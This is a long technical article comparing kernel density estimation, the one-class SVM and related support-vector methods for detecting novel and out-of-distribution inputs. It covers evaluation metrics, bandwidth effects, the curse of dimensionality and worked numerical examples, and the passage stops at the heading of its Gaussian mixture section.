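# Density estimation for detecting novel and out-of-distribution inputs: one-class SVM, kernel density and Gaussian mixtures compared

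## What does it mean for an input to be unlike the training data?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a set of ordinary examples, learning only from those examples. In machine learning it often serves as a safeguard for another model. Developers train and test a model on data from one source, and the accuracy they measure holds for more data from that source, but other kinds of input arrive once the model is in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and, without some check, assigns it to a category of food. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European cars that is shown a Chinese sign.

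One defence is to fit a separate detector to the ordinary data alone and have it flag atypical inputs. Kernel density estimation (KDE), the one-class support vector machine (SVM) and the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) are three long-established detectors of this kind. All three assume that most ordinary data occupy a limited region of the space of possible inputs, while other data may fall anywhere in that space. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this the concentration assumption.

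Much of the early work dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to use neural networks in industry but had trouble showing that the outputs would stay reliable. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) identifies novel inputs as an important source of error. It measures novelty with a kernel density estimate and demonstrates the method on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko's *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994) grows a Gaussian mixture on examples of normal states and applies it to the detection of epileptic seizures. Moya and Hush (1996) trained neural networks under extra constraints so that the decision boundary would close around the data. Tax's doctoral thesis, *One-class classification* (2001), compares density and boundary methods and credits the term "one-class classification"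 to a 1993 paper by Moya and colleagues.

### Novelties, outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

Novelty detection and outlier detection are often confused. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes them by whether the training data contain outliers. Novelty detection starts with training data free of outliers and tests whether a new observation belongs with them. Outlier detection looks for outliers already in the data. It has to assume that they are scattered, because a dense cluster of them would look like ordinary data. A novelty detector can handle a dense cluster of novelties if the cluster lies where the training data are sparse. The follow-up survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) puts outlier detection in a separate category because the method has access to all the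 observations from the start.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs to a deployed model that are unlike its training data. According to Yang and colleagues, the term emerged in 2017, after researchers noticed that neural classifiers were often overconfident about kinds of images and texts absent from their training data. In a typical test, the ordinary data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the detector must distinguish it from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This change in classes is called semantic shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Whether a detector should flag the night images depends on the application. A good classifier should still classify them correctly, so most OOD research concentrates on new classes. In medical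 imaging, though, a hospital may want the model to reject any input that differs from its training data in any way.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Ruff and colleagues report a distinction in which, for a detector trained on cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. Whichever term is used, a detector fitted to clean data must decide whether an input comes from the distribution that produced the training data (in-distribution) or from another one.

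### Learning without counter-examples

Examples of novel inputs are seldom plentiful enough to train an ordinary two-class classifier. In Tax's example of a machine monitored by sensors, readings from normal operation cost almost nothing, but a full set of fault readings would require destroying the machine in every possible way. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about autonomous vehicles, for which some situations are too rare, expensive or dangerous to record. Even a good collection of known faults gives little information about a new kind of fault.

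This leaves half of the problem unmeasured. A developer can count how many ordinary inputs the detector wrongly flags, but has no sample from which to count the novel inputs it lets through. A detector that accepted everything would look perfect. To get any further one has to assume something about where novel inputs fall, and the usual assumption is that they spread evenly over the space. Write $p(x)$ for the density of ordinary inputs at the point $x$, $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are ordinary, and $u$ for the constant density of the novel ones. Bayes' rule then gives

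$$P(\text{ordinary} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x)}{\pi\, p(x) + (1-\pi)\, u}.$$

The right-hand side depends on $x$ only through $p(x)$ and rises with it. Ranking inputs by density therefore ranks them by the probability that they are ordinary, and the ranking does not depend on $\pi$ or $u$, which are both unknown. This justifies treating low density as a sign of novelty, but only to the extent that novel inputs are spread evenly, as assumed here. Density ranks novel inputs badly if they cluster where ordinary inputs also occur, and, as Tax notes, nobody can check for this without some examples of novel inputs.

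### A score, a threshold and a region

Every detector in this family combines a novelty score $s(x)$, which grows as $x$ looks less like the training data, with a threshold $t$, and flags $x$ if $s(x) > t$. Developers commonly set the threshold from the scores of ordinary data, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. For a density model, the natural score is $s(x) = -\log p(x)$. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking intact, so the score need not be a true probability density. Software differs on the sign, and scikit-learn reverses the convention used here by giving ordinary inputs high values and outliers negative ones.

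Geometrically, a threshold on the density cuts out a region. The density level set at height $\tau$ is the set of points where the density is greater than $\tau$:

$$C = \{x : p(x) > \tau\}.$$

Raising $\tau$ shrinks the region towards the peaks of the density. If we accept flagging a share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs, we can choose the height $\tau_\alpha$ at which the level set contains the remaining $1-\alpha$ of the ordinary distribution. This level set is also the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that contains that share. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension with $\alpha = 0.05$, the level set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also contains 95% of the distribution, but its length is 4.08. Shifting the interval to the right removes a stretch of fairly high density on the left, which must be replaced by a longer stretch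 of low density on the right. The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Minimum volume matters because, if novel inputs are spread evenly, the smallest region contains the fewest of them.

One way to find such a region is to estimate $p(x)$ everywhere and then apply a threshold, as KDE and the GMM do. Another is to look for the region directly. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), who present the one-class SVM in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, defend the direct approach with Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem than the one at hand. A full density gives the level sets at every threshold, but the detector uses only one, and Ruff and colleagues accordingly call density estimation the approach that needs the most samples. Another argument for the direct approach is that an engineer may be able to record the range of normal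 conditions without recording each in its true proportion. Tax expects a boundary method to tolerate such a sample, and a density method to work well when the sample is large and representative.

A density ranks inputs by how unusual they are, whereas a boundary alone only classifies them as usual or unusual. The difference is smaller in practice because the one-class SVM computes a continuous number before applying its cut-off, and that number can also serve as a score.

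### Why detectors work on embeddings

What counts as "unlike the training data" depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because density changes with them. Suppose a quantity $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no value is more typical than another. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is very high near 0 and lowest at 1. A density detector would now rank the objects near 1 as the least typical, although the objects themselves are the same. Schölkopf and colleagues mention this dependence as a difficulty for density estimation. Their own method has a version of it, since what counts as a small region depends on the kernel.

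Raw coordinates are a poor choice for images and text. Ruff and colleagues show a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats in the training set. A detector working on pixels would tend to accept the dog and flag the cat. Developers now usually fit the detector to embeddings instead. A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors, one at each layer, and an embedding is one of these vectors, usually from a late layer, treated as a point in space. In a well-trained network, two pictures of cats have nearby embeddings even when their pixels differ.

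Pretrained networks often need no further training before their embeddings can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that embeddings from unmodified pretrained networks had enough structure for accurate detection without class labels. They compared a local detector with a global one, and the gap between the two disappeared in both language and vision tasks as the representations scaled up. If that holds generally, some of the differences between detectors in older comparisons came from the weaker embeddings used at the time.

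A detector that uses embeddings cannot recover information the network has discarded, such as fine texture or the noise of a particular camera. An input that looks plainly foreign to a person can therefore have an embedding in the middle of the ordinary ones. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines several encoders, the networks that produce embeddings, and finds that none is best for every kind of shift. High-dimensional spaces are a further complication, because the densest region may contain hardly any of the samples.

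### Measuring a detector

To compare detectors, researchers assemble some novel inputs and use them only for testing. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs flagged against the share of ordinary inputs flagged as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

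Suppose twenty ordinary inputs receive the whole-number novelty scores from 1 to 20. Of twenty novel inputs, fifteen score 25.5, four score 12.5 and one scores 4.5. Pairing each novel input with each ordinary one gives 400 pairs. Each of the fifteen scores higher than all 20 ordinary inputs (300 pairs), each of the four scores higher than 12 (48 pairs), and the last scores higher than 4. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the novel input scores higher, which is 352/400, or 0.88.

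AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, looks at a single operating point. Unfortunately researchers compute it in two ways, depending on which class they call positive:

| Convention | Threshold in the example | What FPR@95 counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs are positive | 12, which catches 19 of 20 novel inputs | ordinary inputs flagged (scores 13 to 20) | 8 of 20, or 40% |
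| Ordinary inputs are positive | 19, which accepts 19 of 20 ordinary inputs | novel inputs accepted (scores 4.5 and 12.5) | 5 of 20, or 25% |

Both rows use the same detector and data. If we reverse the example, so that the ordinary scores have the stragglers and the novel scores are evenly spaced, the AUROC is still 0.88 but the 40% and the 25% swap. So changing the convention can change which of two detectors ranks higher.

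Both conventions are in current use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and measures the share of clean inputs flagged. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), an image benchmark, sets it to accept 95% of ordinary images and measures the share of novel ones also accepted. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) does the same, and warns that other studies do the opposite. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, mixes the two. It treats novel inputs as positive but defines FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ordinary data are correctly classified. Taken literally, this would give every detector a score of 5%, because the false positives would be the 5% of ordinary inputs that were misclassified. The definition works only if ordinary inputs are treated as positive for this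 measure. Under either convention, lower is better, and a detector no better than chance scores about 95%.

The reliability of an FPR@95 figure depends more on which novel data are used than on how many. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* has only 655 novel images, which gives a margin of error of less than ±3.9 percentage points. Results on random 655-image subsets of the other datasets varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points, compared with a spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points between datasets.

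Neither measure accounts for how rare novel inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are novel, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of the ordinary ones raises about 500 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

### Scores made of bumps

The detectors have more in common than their names suggest. With the usual Gaussian kernel, each computes a sum of bumps,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} w_j\, k_j(x),$$

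where $k_j$ is a bell-shaped function that is highest at its own centre and falls away with distance, and $w_j$ is its weight. A point near many heavy bumps gets a large $f(x)$ and so a low novelty score. The detectors differ in how many bumps they use and where the bumps come from.

| Detector | Bumps | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | one on every training point, all of the same width | equal |
| One-class SVM | one on each support vector, a training point that the method has to keep; all of the same width | learned |
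| GMM | a few, with centres and shapes fitted to the data | fitted |
| Single Gaussian | one, centred on the mean and shaped by the spread of the data | a single weight of 1 |

Schölkopf and colleagues show that the one-class SVM becomes a kernel density estimate with a threshold as its setting $\nu$ approaches 1, because every training point then becomes a support vector with the same weight. This setting is an upper limit on the share of training points left outside the boundary. A GMM with one component is a single Gaussian, so its level sets are ellipsoids around the mean. Its novelty score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's spread.

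## How do kernel density estimation and the one-class SVM score an input?

KDE and the one-class SVM both score an input by adding up kernels of equal width centred on training points, but they weight those kernels differently.

### Kernel density estimation

A simple way to estimate a density on a line is to count the training points within a distance $h$ of $x$ and divide by $2hn$, where $n$ is the number of training points. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, calls this the naive estimator. It is equivalent to placing a box of width $2h$ on each training point and adding up the boxes, so the estimate jumps wherever a box begins or ends. KDE removes the jumps by replacing the boxes with smooth bumps. Fix and Hodges proposed density estimates of this kind in 1951 to allow classification without rigid assumptions about the shape of the data. Papers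 on novelty detection often call KDE the "Parzen window" method, after Emanuel Parzen.

For training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $d$ coordinates each, KDE with a Gaussian bump is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,h^d}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the standard deviation of each bump. The factor in front of the exponential gives each bump a total mass of 1, so their average is also a probability density. Bumps can have other shapes, but the usual choice is a density with a single peak, symmetric about zero (Sheather, 2004). According to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation*, the choice of shape is not crucial but the choice of $h$ is. The notes also recommend first rescaling the coordinates to equal variance, because the formula applies one $h$ in every direction.

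In a one-dimensional example with training points at 1, 2, 3 and 7 and $h = 1$, the input 5 is at distances 4, 3, 2 and 2 from the training points. The exponentials are 0.0003, 0.0111, 0.1353 and 0.1353, and their average is 0.0705. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ gives a density of 0.0281, so the novelty score $-\log \hat p(5)$ is 3.57. The input 2.5, in the middle of the cluster, scores 1.57, and the input 10, beyond all the training points, scores 6.81.

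The training point at 7 scores 2.30, and nearly all of its density comes from its own bump. Every training point has such a bump and new inputs don't, so ordinary new inputs tend to score higher than the training points did. A threshold set on the training points' scores would therefore flag too many ordinary new inputs.

### What the bandwidth changes

The same four training points give very different rankings at different bandwidths:

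| Input | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 1$ | $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (midway between two training points) | 11.8 | 1.57 | 2.63 |
| 5 (in the gap) | 199.3 | 3.57 | 2.69 |
| 7 (a training point) | 0.0 | 2.30 | 2.88 |
| 10 (beyond all the training points) | 450.0 | 6.81 | 3.39 |

Scores can be compared only within a column. At $h = 0.1$ the bumps are narrow spikes, and the detector in effect memorises the training set. An input at 2.5 looks very unusual, even though there is a training point half a unit away on either side. At $h = 5$ the bumps merge into one broad hill, and the empty gap at 5 looks more ordinary than the training point at 7.

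Both extremes correspond to simpler detectors. When $h$ is very small, the nearest training point contributes almost the whole sum. The novelty score is then roughly the squared distance to that point, divided by $2h^2$, plus a constant. KDE therefore ranks inputs as a nearest-neighbour detector would. When $h$ is very large, we can replace each exponential $e^{-t}$ by $1 - t$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2 + v}{2h^2},$$

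where $\bar x$ is the mean of the training points and $v$ is their average squared distance from it. Only the distance to the mean now depends on $x$. In the example the mean is 3.25, and the scores at $h = 5$ do rise with distance from 3.25.

Between these extremes, the right amount of smoothing depends on how fine the data's structure is. The Carnegie Mellon notes illustrate this with a density that has half its mass in a standard Gaussian and the other half in five narrow spikes. With 1,000 samples, a bandwidth of 0.05 gave a reasonable picture of the spikes, while 0.005 gave a ragged curve and 0.5 smoothed the spikes away. A novelty detector built on the ragged curve would flag ordinary inputs that fall between samples, and one built on the oversmoothed curve would give similar scores to inputs on the spikes and inputs in the valleys between them.

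Sometimes no single bandwidth suits all of the data. Silverman shows this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which run from 1 day to 737 but are mostly under five months. A bandwidth of 20 days produces many spurious bumps in the long right-hand tail. A bandwidth of 60 days still leaves a slight bump there and makes the main peak too wide. This is a problem for novelty detection because a threshold that flags a few per cent of ordinary inputs usually falls in the tails. One remedy is to give each training point its own bandwidth, wider where the data are sparse, but this means choosing many bandwidths instead of one.

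### The curse of dimensionality

KDE needs far more data as the number of dimensions grows. Its density estimate at $x$ depends on training points within a few bandwidths of $x$, and in many dimensions there are hardly any. If the data fill a unit cube evenly, a smaller cube with sides of 0.1 contains a tenth of the data in one dimension, a hundredth in two, and one ten-billionth in ten.

Widening the bumps brings in more points but blurs the estimate. For a density with roughly bounded second derivatives, the blurring adds an error (the bias) proportional to $h^2$, or $h^4$ once squared. The randomness of the sample adds a variance proportional to $1/(nh^d)$, since $nh^d$ is, up to a constant, the number of points within reach. The total is smallest when the two terms are of similar size. This happens when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, and the mean squared error then falls as

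$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

Halving this error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and about 11 times as much in ten. No estimator can achieve a faster rate than KDE for all densities of this smoothness, according to a theorem in Carnegie Mellon University's notes.

*The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, uses the rate to calculate how many points are needed in higher dimensions to match the error bound for 100 points in one dimension. The second column of the table below lists these sample sizes. They show only how the required sample size grows with dimension and leave out the constants, which also depend on the dimension.

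An exact calculation is possible when the data come from a standard Gaussian. At the centre of the distribution, the expected squared error of KDE, as a fraction of the squared true density, is

$$\left[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right]^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[(2h^2+h^4)^{-d/2}-(1+h^2)^{-d}\right].$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The third column shows the smallest $n$ that reduces this fraction to 0.1 when $h$ is the best possible. The largest value is rounded.

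| Dimensions | Points needed to match the error bound of 100 points in one dimension | Points needed for a relative squared error of 0.1 at the centre of a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 251 | 19 |
| 3 | 631 | 67 |
| 5 | 3,981 | 768 |
| 8 | 63,096 | 43,700 |

In ten dimensions, the Gaussian calculation gives about 842,000 points. That figure is for estimating a smooth, single-peaked density at its peak, with a bandwidth chosen using the true density. A novelty detector works mostly in the tails, where data are scarcer. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and for 768 dimensions the rule behind the second column gives about $10^{309}$ points.

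KDE can still be useful on embeddings because a detector does not need an accurate density. If $h$ stays fixed as the data grow, KDE converges to a blurred density, the distribution of an ordinary input plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $h$. The largest error in estimating this blurred density shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ in any dimension, although the constant factor grows with dimension. The blurred density is good enough for novelty detection if it puts inputs on the correct side of the threshold.

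The blurred density exists even when the data have no true density. For example, if two-dimensional data lie exactly on a circle, any density there would have to be infinite because the circle has no area. Something similar can happen with embeddings whose coordinates depend heavily on one another. Schölkopf and colleagues mention such distributions as one reason to look for a region directly, which they do with the one-class SVM.

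### Separating the data from the origin

The word "kernel" has one meaning in KDE and another in the one-class SVM. In KDE it refers to the shape of the bump, which must have a total mass of 1. In an SVM it is a measure of similarity $k(x, y)$ that equals a dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi$ is some map from inputs to vectors. Such a map exists exactly when $k$ is symmetric and positive definite, which means that

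$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$$

for any points $x_i$ and any real numbers $c_i$. Cuturi (2009), in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*, points out that some popular bumps fail this test. One is the Epanechnikov kernel, which has the shape of an upside-down parabola. The Gaussian passes, so it can serve in both methods. The one-class SVM uses it without the normalising factor:

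$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The vectors $\Phi(x)$ belong to an infinite-dimensional space called the feature space. The algorithm never has to compute them, because it uses only their dot products, which the kernel function computes directly from the inputs.

With the Gaussian kernel, every input has similarity $k(x,x) = 1$ with itself, so every $\Phi(x)$ lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin of the feature space. The kernel is also positive for every pair of inputs, so the angle between any two of these vectors is less than 90°. In the example with $h = 1$, the training points 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.607, which corresponds to an angle of about 53°. The angle between 1 and 3 is about 82°, and the angle between 3 and 7 is just under 90°.

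Since all the vectors point in broadly the same direction, a flat surface, or hyperplane, can separate them from the origin. With other kernels this may be impossible. The one-class SVM finds the hyperplane that is as far from the origin as possible while leaving most of the training vectors on the far side. This hyperplane cuts off a cap of the sphere that contains most of the training data. In the input space, the boundary of the cap can be a complicated curve and may consist of several separate pieces.

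The origin stands in for the missing examples of novelty. An input far from all the training points has a vector of length 1 that is almost perpendicular to every training vector. Its component along the hyperplane's normal is therefore close to zero, which is the origin's value, so the input falls on the origin's side.

Vapnik and Lerner had separated unlabelled data from the origin in 1963, but their version allowed only flat boundaries in the input space and could not leave any outliers outside. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that these two restrictions may be why the idea then lay unused for more than three decades. They removed the first with the kernel and the second with slack variables. Their optimisation problem is

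$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and the offset $\rho$ fixes the hyperplane's position. The hyperplane's distance from the origin is $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$, so a shorter $w$ or a larger $\rho$ moves it farther away. The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which training point $i$ falls short of the hyperplane, and it is zero for a point on the correct side. The setting $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the SVM penalizes slack, and a smaller $\nu$ means a larger penalty for leaving a point on the wrong side.

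### How the SVM chooses its weights

This primal problem involves the vector $w$, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The usual way round this is to attach a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each constraint on $w\cdot\Phi(x_i)$ and a multiplier $\beta_i \ge 0$ to each constraint $\xi_i \ge 0$, and then set the derivatives with respect to $w$, $\xi_i$ and $\rho$ to zero. This gives

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i + \beta_i = \frac{1}{\nu n}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

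The first equation makes $w$ a weighted average of the training vectors. The second caps each weight at $1/(\nu n)$, because $\beta_i$ cannot be negative. Substituting all three back leaves the dual problem, which contains only the weights and the kernel:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu n},\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i = 1.$$

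The detector then computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

and flags $x$ if $f(x) < \rho$. As a novelty score we can use $\rho - f(x)$, which is higher for stranger inputs.

The dual minimizes a sum that is large when very similar points both have large weights, so the solution avoids giving large weights to neighbours. A point in the middle of a cluster is similar to everything around it and tends to get less weight than points at the cluster's edge. An isolated point is not similar to any other point and gets a large weight. Only the support vectors, the points with $\alpha_i > 0$, appear in $f(x)$, so the detector doesn't need to store the other training points.

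A training point's weight also limits where the point can lie relative to the boundary. If the weight is zero, the point is on or inside the boundary. If the weight is strictly between zero and the cap, the point is on the boundary, and evaluating $f$ there gives the value of $\rho$. If the weight is at the cap, the point is on or outside the boundary.

### What ν controls

These conditions imply the ν-property, which is that $\nu$ is an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. Every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu n)$, and the weights sum to 1, so at most $\nu n$ points can lie outside. No support vector can have more than the maximum weight, so it takes at least $\nu n$ of them to reach a sum of 1.

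The dual is small enough to solve by hand for the training points 1, 2, 3 and 7 with $h = 1$:

| $\nu$ | $\nu n$ | Weights on 1, 2, 3 and 7 | $\rho$ | Points outside | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.319, 0, 0.319, 0.362 | 0.362 | none | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.321, 0, 0.321, 0.357 | 0.365 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.3125, 0.0625, 0.3125, 0.3125 | 0.442 | 1, 3 and 7 | 4 |

In the first row, none of the weights reaches the cap of 0.5, and the solution is the same for every $\nu$ up to about 0.69. The point at 2, in the middle of the cluster, gets no weight. At $\nu = 0.7$, the cap falls just below the weight that the isolated point at 7 would otherwise receive, and that point drops out of the region. The bounds can be loose with so little data. For example, $\nu = 0.5$ allows two points outside the region, but there are none.

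Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, the fraction of training points outside the boundary and the fraction that are support vectors both converge to $\nu$. They assume independent samples, a distribution that gives no single point positive probability, and a smooth (analytic), non-constant kernel such as the Gaussian.

The cap also limits the damage that a bad training point can do. Once a point is outside and has its maximum weight, moving it further out along the direction of $w$ does not change the hyperplane. In a two-dimensional example, a few stray points in one corner had almost no influence on the boundary at $\nu = 0.5$ but did affect it at $\nu = 0.1$. Schölkopf and colleagues also made these points affect the boundary at $\nu = 0.5$ by narrowing the kernel, so that the method treated them as structure in the data. Which points count as outliers therefore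 depends on both $\nu$ and the kernel width.

The ν-property applies to the training points, and new ordinary inputs may fall outside the accepted region more often. In the first row of the table, $f$ almost exactly equals $\rho$ at 7 and falls on both sides, so the detector accepts 7 but hardly anything near it. An ordinary input at 7.2 would trigger an alarm. Schölkopf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theoretical bounds on new data and recommend a threshold of $\eta\rho$, with $\eta$ somewhat less than 1. Their theory does not give a value for $\eta$, but in the example $\eta = 0.9$ would extend the accepted region around 7 to about 6.5 to 7.5.

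Their test on real data used 2,007 small images of handwritten digits from the USPS postal dataset, which is known to contain some mislabelled and badly cropped examples. They added each image's label as ten extra coordinates, set $\nu$ to 5% and inspected the 20 images that the detector ranked as most unusual. Most were atypical or mislabelled. This is encouraging, but the detector was ranking the images it had trained on, so the experiment tested outlier detection rather than novelty detection. They also did not report how many faulty images the detector missed.

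### The smallest enclosing ball

Tax and his colleague Robert Duin approached the same problem by drawing a ball around the data. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, look for the smallest sphere that contains the training set. The method is now known as support vector data description (SVDD). In the notation of Chang, Lee and Lin, the ball has centre $a$ and radius $R$ in the feature space, and the problem is

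$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\ \ R^2 + C\sum_i\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\Phi(x_i)-a\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for leaving a point outside the ball. SVDD flags an input if its vector is more than $R$ from the centre. A ball is a natural way to describe ordinary data, and it gives no special role to the origin.

With a Gaussian kernel the two methods nevertheless make the same decisions. The dual of SVDD is

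$$\max_\alpha\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x_i) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

Since $k(x_i,x_i) = 1$ and the weights sum to 1, the first sum is always 1 and has no effect on the solution. What remains is the one-class SVM's dual, with $C$ in place of $1/(\nu n)$. If we set $C = 1/(\nu n)$, both methods find the same weights. The centre of the ball is $a = \sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(x_i)$, which is the SVM's vector $w$, and the squared distance of an input from it is

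$$\lVert\Phi(x)-a\rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert a\rVert^2 - 2f(x).$$

A larger distance from the centre therefore means a smaller $f(x)$, so SVDD ranks inputs exactly as the one-class SVM does. The boundaries also match, because both methods place them at the support vectors whose weights are below the cap. In the example with $\nu = 0.5$, the input 3.5 has $f(3.5) = 0.296$, which is below $\rho = 0.362$, and its squared distance from the centre is 0.770, which is above the squared radius of 0.638, so both methods flag it.

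SVDD and the one-class SVM agree because all the vectors lie on a sphere around the origin, and a ball and a half-space can each cut the same cap from that sphere. Marques, Swersky and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation of Outlier Detection and One-Class Classification*, therefore treat the two boundaries as the same, under certain conditions, for any kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$. The equivalence fails for a plain dot product, $k(x,y) = x\cdot y$, because the vectors then have different lengths. In that case SVDD draws an ordinary ball around the data, while the one-class SVM draws a flat surface between the data and the origin.

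*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) describes domain-based methods as attractive because they learn an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about the distribution. The bandwidth is still an assumption, since it determines how far apart two inputs can be before the detector treats them as unrelated.

### Where the two methods coincide

At $\nu = 1$ the cap on each weight is $1/n$. There are $n$ weights and they must sum to 1, so every one of them has to equal $1/n$. There is nothing left to optimise, and the SVM's function becomes

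$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n k(x_i,x) = (2\pi)^{d/2}\,h^d\;\hat p(x).$$

The factor in front of $\hat p(x)$ is the same for every input, so the one-class SVM at $\nu = 1$ ranks inputs exactly as KDE does with the same bandwidth, and the two have the same AUROC on any test set. The SVM's offset $\rho$ is not a useful threshold at this setting, because any value at or above the highest $f$ among the training points solves the problem and leaves no training point strictly inside the boundary.

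As $\nu$ falls, the cap rises, the solution can move weight away from crowded areas, and the sum usually becomes sparser. With 10,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$, the detector needs at least 500 support vectors, and often not many more. Scoring a new input therefore takes less computation than with KDE.

The sparser sum's weights still add up to 1, so with the right scaling it is a probability density, but for a sample that over-represents the edges of the data and no longer for ordinary inputs. This can change the ranking of inputs. With equal weights, $f$ is 0.313 at the input 3.5 and 0.250 at 7, so 3.5 is more typical under KDE. It lies next to a cluster of three points, whereas 7 is on its own. The one-class SVM at $\nu = 0.5$ reverses the order, giving 0.296 at 3.5 and 0.362 at 7.

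Which ranking is better depends on what the point at 7 represents. If it is a legitimate operating condition that the engineers recorded only once, it should score like the edge of the cluster, as it does under the SVM. Tax expects boundary methods to do well on this kind of sample. If it is a recording error, KDE's lower value is more useful, and the SVM needs a higher $\nu$ to exclude the point. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, not just one boundary, so it partly evaluates a small-$\nu$ SVM on an ordering that the SVM was not trained to produce.

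The size of this difference also depends on the bandwidth $h$. If $h$ is so small that the similarity between any two training points is close to zero, the one-class SVM approximately minimises $\sum_i\alpha_i^2$, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. It then behaves like KDE whatever the value of $\nu$, and almost every training point becomes a support vector. This can easily happen by accident with embeddings, because distances between points tend to grow with the number of coordinates, so a bandwidth that suits a few dimensions can be far too narrow for several hundred.

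If $h$ is very large, KDE ranks inputs by their distance from the mean of the training points, as shown earlier, and the one-class SVM with a small $\nu$ ranks them by their distance from the centre of the smallest ball enclosing those points in the input space. For the points 1, 2, 3 and 7, the mean is 3.25 and the centre of the ball is 4. KDE would therefore score an input at 7.5 as more unusual than one at 0, while the one-class SVM would do the reverse.

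## How does a Gaussian mixture score an input?

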